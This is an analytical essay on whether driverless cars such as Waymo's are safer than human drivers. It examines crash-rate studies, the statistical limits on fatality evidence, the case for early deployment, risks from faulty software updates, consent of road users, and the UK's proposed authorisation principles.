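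Many of the crashes that companies reported were trivial. Companies had to report almost any contact, whereas people don't call the police about every scratched bumper, and more than half of human drivers' crashes never appear in a police report. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, discounting damage to expensive sensors. They counted doubtful cases as reportable.

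By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo was not yet driving without a person. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The judgement about what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The researchers judged 17% of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample reportable. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of them, or 55%, were reportable.

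The study could not compare people and Waymo's cars on the same streets or at the same hours. Its human benchmark for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that difference means almost nothing because Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate.

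### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. Its human benchmarks come from police crash records and state mileage data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks.

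Waymo now applies the same methods on its website to 271.3 million miles driven in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below a human benchmark of 3.77. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The benchmark covers only surface streets, and Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported.

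Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The allowance has a larger effect on the absolute numbers. In a September 2026 post, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, assuming one injured person for each crash prevented. Without the allowance, the number would be about 510.

The choice of streets matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from comparing different streets. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on Waymo's benchmark and 76% fewer on IIHS's. The evidence therefore establishes well that they have fewer injury crashes, but not the exact percentage.

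Comparisons with human drivers also depend on time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo's analysis of 127 million miles up to September 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average. Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles at those hours than human drivers do. They had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than a human benchmark with the same mix of places and times. The adjustment is fair, but it gives more weight to the hours when drunk and tired people are on the road.

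All these studies compare the cars with people as they actually drive, so they do not show how the cars compare with an attentive, sober driver. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point, and add that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% below the benchmark. This reply is convincing because empty cars may exaggerate the reduction in injuries but can't explain a similar reduction in airbag crashes.

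The average crash rate could also fall while one group of road users faces more danger. Koopman's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* includes this "risk transfer" among the concerns that a net failure rate leaves out. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that was probably chance. It was based on only three crashes, and Waymo's much larger record has 9 cyclist injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 65.

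### Whether automated cars crash in different ways

If automated cars fail for different reasons from people, we might expect them to have different kinds of crashes. Jang (2026) tested this in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* by comparing the mix of crash types. The method does not need mileage data, so it can include companies that do not publish any.

Jang reduced the federal reports to 2,450 incidents between 2021 and 2026. Only 828 of these could be compared with human crashes, because the national sample of police-reported crashes used for the comparison ended in 2024. The main results come from the 576 with no driver on board, 79% of them Waymo's. Jang used a language model to assign each crash to one of the types in the human data, based on the company's description. Jang repeated the comparison with several definitions of a crash serious enough to count and accepted a difference only if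 it held under all of them.

Two types of crash made up a smaller share of the automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road into a pole, the automated cars' share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, it was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

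These ratios compare shares of crashes, and are easy to mistake for ratios of crash rates. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them single-vehicle. An automated fleet has 30 crashes over the same distance, 3 of them single-vehicle. Its single-vehicle share is half the human share (10% against 20%), but its single-vehicle crash rate is 15% of the human rate. Another fleet has 300 crashes over that distance, 30 of them single-vehicle. Its share is also half the human share, but it has one and a half times as many single-vehicle crashes as the human drivers.

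IIHS mileage data show that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often per mile than human drivers. Their single-vehicle crash rate was 0.15 times the human rate, and their total crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate. The share of Waymo's crashes that involved a single vehicle was therefore about 0.47 times the human share, which is within Jang's range, although the definitions differ slightly.

The result for turns is less certain. Jang could check the language model's labels for single-vehicle crashes against other fields in the reports, and correcting the errors made the difference larger. No field identifies turns across another vehicle's path, so Jang could not check those labels the same way. Jang instead counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The automated cars' share was still lower in most comparisons, but it was not lower once Jang adjusted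 the human sample to resemble the places where automated cars drive. A company may also plan routes with fewer difficult left turns, which would lower the share even if its cars were no better at making them.

Jang also examined which car hit the other in rear-end crashes. Across all human drivers, there is one striking car for each car struck. Automated cars struck another vehicle 0.121 times for each time they were struck, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The method uses the number of times a car is struck as a substitute for its mileage, assuming that cars that are driven more are struck more often.

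This assumption would fail if automated cars caused others to hit them by braking abruptly. The ratio would then look good partly because of that fault. The IIHS study found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, which makes this less likely for Waymo. But there were only 13 such crashes, so the true rates could be about equal.

The different mix of crashes is consistent with automation removing some human failures, because drinking, speeding and falling asleep cause many single-vehicle crashes. But we can learn little from it about failures that human drivers don't share, because crash types describe how vehicles collided, whatever the cause. A fleet could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers for different reasons. Cruise's collision with the articulated bus, for example, counts as an ordinary rear-end crash.

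### Reports that the companies write

Both IIHS and Jang relied on descriptions written by the companies whose cars crashed. Jang measured some of the effect of relying on them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact to calculate the ratio of 0.121. Those also come from the companies, but the location of damage on a car is less open to interpretation than a written description.

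The descriptions are also incomplete. Of 112 crashes in which the form recorded an airbag deployment, 20 had descriptions that didn't mention it, so the language model classified those crashes as too minor to report to the police. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by treating every recorded airbag deployment as reportable, but nearly all the descriptions they read had redactions, and some companies had blacked out the whole text.

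When Jang applied written rules for police reporting to a comparable set of incidents, 26.8% qualified, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count of driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 61%, so ordinary omissions don't overturn the result. A company could distort the record more by deliberately withholding something important, as Cruise did when its first two reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

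### Failures without a collision

The federal data include only crashes. When a Waymo car illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody, the distance it drove is counted as a few hundred metres of crash-free driving. The entries into closed freeway lanes are also missing, both because none led to a collision and because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

Some failures do harm without a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Crash studies will not count a patient's death caused by a late ambulance. Human drivers block ambulances too, but nobody keeps a good count of that either, so it is unclear whether automated cars do it more or less often per mile.

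Waymo also leaves out of its comparison crashes in which nothing touched its own car, such as when a driver swerves round a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist. This is consistent with police data, which do not list untouched vehicles as part of a crash. But the omission could hide a real difference if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than human drivers do, as they did in San Francisco's power cut.

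### One company's record

The low crash rates are for Waymo's cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates cannot be calculated. The study found 41 reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a rate from them. Jang's data offer a little evidence about other companies. Without Waymo, the automated cars' striking ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, and the ratio covers only rear-end crashes.

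Waymo's record may not apply to all of its future driving either. Waymo says on its website that the cities in the comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither the cars' record nor the human benchmark includes snow. In July 2026, the company said it was preparing to drive without anyone at the wheel in Denver, where it snows every winter, and adapting its software to a new Hyundai model. The earlier results are a good reason to expect Waymo's cars to do well there, but they do not measure how well.

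### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a long record without one leaves considerable doubt. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of λ deaths per mile and drives n miles. If the deaths are independent, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−λn)

To find the 95% upper bound, set this chance to 5% and solve for the rate:

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024. If the true death rate were higher than 3/n per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be less than 5%. For Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, this gives an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles. The US rate was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), so Waymo's miles could not rule out a death rate five times the national average.

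Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles. It does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The following table shows what different numbers of deaths would imply.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 272 million |
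| 1 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 705 million |

Even with no deaths, Waymo would only just have driven enough miles to show that its cars are no deadlier than the national average. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2016 calculation by the research organisation RAND that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this, based on the death rate at the time of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

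Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths at the human rate and 44 at the improved rate. Chance alone typically moves a count of 44 up or down by about 6.6, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises RAND's model for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That criticism is fair for a handful of deaths, but the inaccuracy is small with 44. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to demonstrate.

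RAND concluded, in an abstract that Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes, that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release. Waymo has nearly reached RAND's 275 million miles, but it did so by carrying the public, so its mileage does not refute RAND's conclusion.

The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths. Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead, since a single crash can kill several people. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. Against this benchmark, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough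 to show that Waymo's cars were no worse.

Other evidence suggests that the cars do prevent deaths. They rarely have crashes with serious injuries, and deaths should be rarer still. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these were all crashes that human drivers had, so the simulations could not include crashes that only software would cause.

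The 3/n rule applies to any failure that has not yet happened, including one nobody has thought of. A fault that has caused no crashes in 271.3 million miles could still cause one about every 90 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 15 million miles a month from September 2025 to June 2026, and at that pace the fault could cause a crash about every six months. As the fleet grows, such crashes would become more frequent even if the software stayed the same.

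### Why new software makes old miles count for less

The 271.3 million miles combine all of Waymo's software releases, so they do not measure the safety of any single one. Waymo's reasons for combining them are that recent miles dominate and that smaller samples are less conclusive. Both points are true, and about half the miles date from after September 2025. But a release can change how the cars behave in a particular situation, as the August 2025 update did around stopped school buses.

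If we counted only miles driven with the current software release, and it had been on the road for a month, n would be about 15 million. With no deaths, the upper bound would be 20 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the US rate. That is too pessimistic because most of the software carries over from one release to the next, but using all 271.3 million miles is too optimistic because it assumes that nothing important has changed. The right figure lies somewhere in between and depends on what the developer changed, which outsiders usually don't know.

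Injury crashes are common enough to provide a quicker check. Over 15 million miles, about a month of driving for Waymo's cars, human drivers would be expected to have about 57 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars about 10 at their past rate. If a new release had lost most of that advantage, the company could see it within a month. However, the cumulative figure on Waymo's website would barely change. If a faulty release tripled the cars' injury crashes for a month, from 10 to 30, that figure would fall only from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 80% fewer.

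The arithmetic also holds only if the miles are alike and failures are independent. A hundred million miles driven with working traffic lights provide almost no information about what the cars will do when a city loses power. Many days without incident also don't show how bad it would be if many cars failed at once.

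## The argument for deploying early, and where these failures weaken it

Collecting conclusive evidence about deaths from automated driving takes years, and nearly 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If automated cars are even slightly safer than human drivers, more people die with every year of delay. Supporters of early release add that the cars improve by driving, so they would become much safer than people sooner if they were released earlier. They accept that the cars will kill some people but expect human drivers to kill more over the same distance.

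### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, quantify this argument with a model that estimates how many people would die each year with and without automated cars. The user has to supply the assumptions, including how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, how much extra travel they encourage, how much safer ordinary cars become, and whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have.

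The two researchers' main report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two examples.

| | Early release | Delayed release |
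|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Few of the lives saved by deploying early are saved in the first years. If automated cars drive 5% of all miles and are 10% safer than human drivers, they prevent about 200 of 40,000 road deaths a year. Once they drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they prevent 28,800. Early deployment therefore saves lives mainly by making the cars safer and more widely used sooner.

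How much sooner early deployment brings its benefits depends on how long developers would need to reach the higher standard without selling the cars. RAND assumed that the software learns largely from experience on the road, so small test fleets would improve slowly. *The Enemy of Good* concedes that waiting would lead to about as many deaths as deploying early if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but it calls such rapid improvement implausible.

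Waymo's record is mixed evidence on the argument for deploying early. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. If deaths fell by as much, Waymo would meet RAND's 75% standard without widespread deployment. But this progress was not rapid, since Google began the project in 2009, and the 82% figure covers only selected cities.

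Kalra and Groves were more cautious than many people who cite them. They warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and Kalra thought the right standard probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The end of Cruise's service after the dragging in San Francisco suggests that the worry was reasonable. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

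Said (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, reports that Kalra also compared the cars to new human drivers, who have to be on the road to become good drivers. The comparison fails once many cars share the same software. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every car drives like an 18-year-old. People tolerate young drivers partly because there are few of them and others compensate for their mistakes.

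### The doctors' version and Musk's

Since late 2025, some doctors have presented early deployment as a public health issue. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, told NPR that more than 100 people, the equivalent of a planeload, die on US roads every day (NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025)). In a newspaper article that Schneier quotes, he points out that researchers stop a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. In May 2026 he and another doctor, Eric Topol, organised an open letter urging governments to clear the way for automated vehicles (Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026)).

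This version of the argument has better evidence than RAND's, because the doctors could cite crash rates from real driving, while RAND had to assume them. But a medical trial tests the same drug that later patients will get, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software. Its cars' good results from the summer of 2025 therefore did not guarantee that they would stop properly for school buses that autumn.

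Schneier contrasts Slotkin's article with the book *Driving Intelligence*. One of its authors argues that a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. This objection is weak because the people who monitor a trial ask whether more patients die with the drug than without it. The comparison with trials is more useful on consent, since patients have agreed to take part and someone crossing the road in front of an automated car usually hasn't.

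Elon Musk has argued against delay for a decade. In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), he wrote that Tesla's Autopilot was already significantly safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press" or of lawsuits. Taken literally, this objection applies only to delay for bad reasons, not to waiting a month for more tests. Musk also had a financial motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla has a huge incentive to deploy self-driving tech* (2019) pointed out that releasing driverless software would let Tesla book hundreds of millions of dollars in deferred revenue.

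In April 2026 Musk wrote that even if Tesla prevented 90% of the million road deaths a year, it would still face lawsuits over the other 10%. He added, in a passage that Teslarati quotes, that most of the people it had saved wouldn't know. He is right, and this biases how people judge new technology. But Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026) objects that Tesla has published nothing to support a tenfold improvement. It also points out that Musk treats all the remaining deaths alike. Some would result from crashes the software could not prevent and others from crashes it caused, and the lawsuits are mainly about the second kind.

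### A fault that cancels a year's gain in 46 days

Suppose automated cars drive a tenth of all US miles. Human drivers would kill about 4,000 people a year over that distance. If the cars are 20% safer, 3,200 people die and the cars save 800 lives a year.

An update then introduces a fault that triples the cars' death rate, from 3,200 a year to 9,600. The extra 6,400 deaths a year are about 17.5 a day, so the fault kills 800 people in about 46 days and cancels the whole year's gain.

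More generally, let s be the fraction by which the cars are safer than human drivers and k the factor by which the fault multiplies the cars' death rate. Then

days to cancel a year's gain = 365 × s / [(1 − s)(k − 1)]

The formula omits the cars' share of the miles because that share affects the gain and the loss equally, but the cars' safety margin matters a great deal.

| How much safer the cars are | Days if the fault raises deaths by half | Days if it triples them | Days if it multiplies them by ten |
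|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 20 | 5 |
| 20% | 183 | 46 | 10 |
| 50% | 730 | 183 | 41 |
| 80% | 2,920 | 730 | 162 |

RAND's 10% rule would allow cars to be deployed once their death rate is 10% below that of human drivers, so a software update that raised the cars' death rate by 12% would make them more dangerous than human drivers. If their death rate were instead 80% lower, which is close to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, an update that tripled it would still leave it 40% below the human rate.

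A fault this severe seems unlikely on present evidence. No faulty update is publicly known to have come close to tripling a fleet's death rate. Most faults affect a single situation, which limits their effect on total deaths. If 1% of the cars' fatal crashes happened near stopped school buses, deaths there would have to rise about 200-fold to triple the overall rate. The closest case is Uber's test fleet. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that it killed someone much sooner than expected from human death rates. But Uber's system was immature from the start, rather than a good system made dangerous by an update.

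The example also assumes that the fault lasts for weeks. Suppose that a company issues ten updates a year, one update in a hundred has such a fault, and each fault lasts two weeks. The expected loss is then about 25 lives a year, a small part of the 800. But one in a hundred is a guess. Even after 40 updates without such a fault, a company could be 95% confident only that the chance was below about 7% per update. At 7%, the expected loss would be about 170 lives a year, which is serious but much smaller than the gain.

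A fault that affects many cars at once could do the damage much faster. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can reverse it. It takes roughly 25 million privately owned cars to drive a tenth of US miles. If a fault caused a fatal crash in one of every 30,000 of them on the same day, more than 800 people would die before anyone had diagnosed it. Nothing like this has happened, and a company could avoid most of the danger by sending each update to a few cars first. Waymo's fleet of about 4,500 cars is also far too small for a disaster on that scale. But the danger grows with the number of cars that receive the same software, so a small fleet's good record does not show that a large fleet would be safe from such a fault.

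A more basic problem with RAND's 10% rule is that nobody could tell when a car had met it. Demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles, and by the same arithmetic a 10% reduction would take about 20 billion. Kalra admitted in 2017 that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that level of safety. A company might believe that its cars are 10% safer when they are 10% more dangerous, in which case early release would increase deaths from the first day. A large safety margin avoids much of this problem because it can be detected sooner.

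### How quickly the repairs came, and whether they held

Supporters of early release can reply that a company can correct every car at once, which no training could do for human drivers, but the record of these repairs is uneven.

| Fault | Time from first known event to repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, false emergency braking after an update, 2021 | About 2 days | Repair apparently held |
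| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | 2 days | Repair apparently held for the seven months that the cars stayed in service |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | 32 days | Too rare to tell |
| Waymo, stopped school buses, 2025 | 56 days | Violations continued; Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | 79 days | Entries resumed in October |
| Tesla, glare and fog, from 2023 | Work on an update began after 7 months | Tesla thinks the update might have affected three of nine known crashes |

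Sending out a repair took days or weeks, but finding the cause and fixing it in software often took much longer. The two quickest repairs dealt with narrow faults, a lost connection between two chips and a wrong forecast of how a bus would move. The slower repairs mostly required the cars to understand a situation better, such as a construction zone or a camera's loss of vision. Six cases are too few to establish this pattern, but it is plausible because a developer can correct a specific wrong rule more easily than a general weakness in perception.

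Waymo's school bus repair took longer than the 46 days in the example. But a fault that killed 17 people a day would get a faster response than one that had hurt nobody, and Waymo could take its cars off the road the same day. The table also counts from the first known event, although the faults behind the Phoenix pickup collisions and the Cruise dragging may have been in their fleets for about two years by then. Faults that stay hidden that long do little harm in the meantime, but they can become more dangerous as a fleet grows or moves to a new city.

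Human drivers can improve too, as Austin's did once school buses had cameras. But a successful software repair can remove a fault from every car without relying on drivers to remember anything. This is a good argument for software that a company can repair quickly, but it doesn't justify releasing software with known faults in the expectation that the first repair will work.

### Improving the software in customers' cars

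A fleet of customer-owned cars can gather experience far faster than a company-operated one. If an event occurs once every 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered it about three times in their 271.3 million driverless miles, and Tesla's owners about 170 times in the roughly 17 billion miles they have driven with driver assistance. This is a large advantage if RAND is right that automated driving systems improve with more miles.

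The results so far suggest that miles matter less than RAND assumed. In 2016, Musk expected worldwide approval of self-driving to require about 6 billion miles. Tesla's owners have driven nearly three times that distance with driver assistance and still have to supervise, while Waymo drives without anyone at the wheel after about a sixtieth as many miles as Tesla. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo uses lidar and detailed maps in selected areas, while Tesla wants to drive almost anywhere with cameras alone. But it shows that a company with fewer miles can make more progress if it learns more from each mile or attempts an easier task.

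The other main argument for customer fleets is that a person at the wheel can intervene. In August 2026 an owner reported that a Tesla with the latest FSD release had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). One report cannot establish how often this happens, but a robotaxi with the same fault would have had no driver to brake. If drivers prevented half of the extra deaths in the 46-day example, the time would increase to 91 days.

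That protection depends on drivers paying attention, and they have less reason to as the software improves. MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) points out that drivers need time to understand a situation before they can take over, and that they have no formal training with these systems. It concludes that systems that rely on a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones. Even Uber's operator in Tempe, who was employed to watch the road, was looking down for much of the drive.

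Tesla's advertising makes this harder. The older drivers who need the system most may be the least able to supervise it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). In September 2026, Musk promoted a video in which a 98-year-old owner admitted not watching the road (Lambert, 2026, *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*). FSD may still be safer than some older drivers' own driving, but the software is then the main safeguard, and Tesla should show that it is good enough for that role.

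A supervised system can even make a safe car slightly less safe without anyone noticing. Koopman and Widen describe how automatic emergency braking might prevent many crashes while the automation in the same car causes a few more. The car would still beat the national average, and its maker could credit the automation. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment. This is one estimate for one feature, but it shows why a comparison with the average car can't establish that supervised driving saves lives. (Supervision also hides the software's own errors, and drivers may not catch them at all in glare that dazzles the camera and the person together.)

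A company-operated robotaxi has no such supervisor, so its software has to be much better before release, and a serious error is more likely to show up in its crash record. The company can also choose the streets, clean the sensors and inspect a car the same evening. Remote staff give some help, but the power cut in San Francisco and the wrong answer in Austin showed how limited it can be.

Withdrawal is easier for the company too, though the difference is less technical than it seems. Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day, and in 2021 Tesla cancelled a release and switched off features in owners' cars within hours. But Tesla now has 1.48 million FSD subscribers who pay for the service and may depend on it, so switching it off would have far greater consequences than it did with a small early-access group. A company is more likely to hesitate when the evidence is unclear. NHTSA has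 been investigating crashes in glare and fog for more than two years without a recall.

The advantages of running its own fleet are mostly opportunities that a company can fail to use. Such a company isn't necessarily more open about its crashes, for example. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a report that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 incidents in Austin in their first months, and that Tesla had blacked out the description of every one. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, published their descriptions.

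### People who never agreed to take part

Koopman and Widen describe early deployment as a transfer of risk, in which present road users may face more danger so that future ones face less. The people who bear that risk may never get the benefit, which is also uncertain, and some of them never agreed to the risk. A Tesla owner who switches on FSD agrees to supervise it, but the pedestrian whom a Tesla killed in poor visibility in November 2023 had made no such choice, nor had the children getting off school buses in Austin when Waymo's cars drove past.

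Asking every pedestrian for permission would be impractical, and nobody does so for learner drivers either. A public authority can decide on pedestrians' behalf, as California does when it issues or restricts permits for driverless cars. The United States has no such step for driver assistance in customers' cars, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before release.

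Europe does require approval, and a committee is due to vote on Tesla's system on 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026). Matta's *Tesla FSD* reports that the European Commission still wants changes on safety grounds. An authority can only give meaningful consent if it has sound information, but The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026) reports that Tesla gave European regulators safety figures that independent researchers call misleading, and that the figures helped it win approval in the Netherlands.

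Victims' families may also be unable to learn what happened. When a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, Tesla's report confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but withheld details (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the software caused the crash or merely failed to prevent it.

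### When a lower total is enough

Koopman gives an extreme example of a drop in road deaths that few people would accept. In it, all cars are automated and US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, and uses it only to show that the total number of deaths isn't all that matters.

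There are two objections to the cars in this example. They make schoolchildren far less safe than before, and such a uniform fault should be easy to correct. The conclusion changes if neither objection applies. Suppose the 10,000 deaths were spread among road users much as they are today, but 1,000 of them came from strange software errors no attentive person would make. Every group would still be much safer. A pedestrian who cared about staying alive would choose these cars over human drivers, even knowing that a few pedestrians would die in crashes an attentive driver would have avoided.

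New victims are therefore not a sufficient reason to reject a safer system, since almost any change to traffic alters who dies. Early airbags killed some people, including children in front seats, but they saved many more, and manufacturers redesigned them rather than abandoning them. A lower death toll is a much weaker justification, however, when one group gets the benefit and another bears the added risk. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of cars that save 1,000 occupants but kill 100 more pedestrians, and doubt that the public would accept that trade. Someone might reasonably accept it if it were the only way to save a net 900 lives, but there is usually another way.

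By this standard, Waymo's record is fairly strong for pedestrians and cyclists, who have had far fewer injury crashes with its cars than expected from human benchmarks. The record is much less informative about road workers in closed lanes or children boarding buses, because these groups are small and nobody has published injury rates for them that would allow a comparison.

Human drivers can also be the wrong comparison when a fault is already known. If Waymo had kept its cars away from school bus stops in the autumn of 2025, it would have preserved almost all of the reduction in injuries without exposing the children there to the fault. The reduction was a good reason to keep the service running, but it could not justify leaving out a minor restriction that would have reduced injuries further.

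## Release rules that look beyond the average crash rate

Waymo decided for itself whether to keep its cars away from stopped school buses. A regulator can settle such questions in advance by setting rules for what a company must show before releasing software and when it must restrict or withdraw its cars. A rule based only on the average crash rate would have allowed the faulty school bus update, since no car hit anyone. Governments have adopted or proposed broader rules, but these differ in whether and how soon they would catch a failure that human drivers do not share.

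### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for government-authorised self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The law already holds human drivers to the careful and competent standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. That standard is higher than the average driver's level of safety, and close to that of the attentive, sober driver used as the comparison for failures that human drivers do not share.

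The UK government has to turn this phrase into a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider before authorising a vehicle. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's June consultation document, contains a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

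Most of the ten draft principles describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and temporary restrictions such as roadworks, adapt to the weather, respond to instructions from the emergency services, and recognise the limits of its abilities. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British deployments will be too small in the next few years to show whether a vehicle has met such a target, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise it.

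Judging behaviour catches many failures that a crash rate misses. A car that drives past children getting off a school bus fails the test even if it hits nobody, because a careful driver would have waited. Britain has no stop-arm law, but drivers there must stop for a school crossing patrol, so examiners could easily set an equivalent test. A car also fails if it carries on at full speed into glare or through a row of cones. The examiner can fail it without knowing which part of the software went wrong.

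The weakness of an examination is that a later software update can make a car less safe. An examiner might have passed Waymo's cars in July 2025, a month before the release that made the school bus fault much worse. The draft principles do not cover software updates. The government intends to handle them through the conditions attached to each authorisation, but it has not yet consulted on the details of authorisation.

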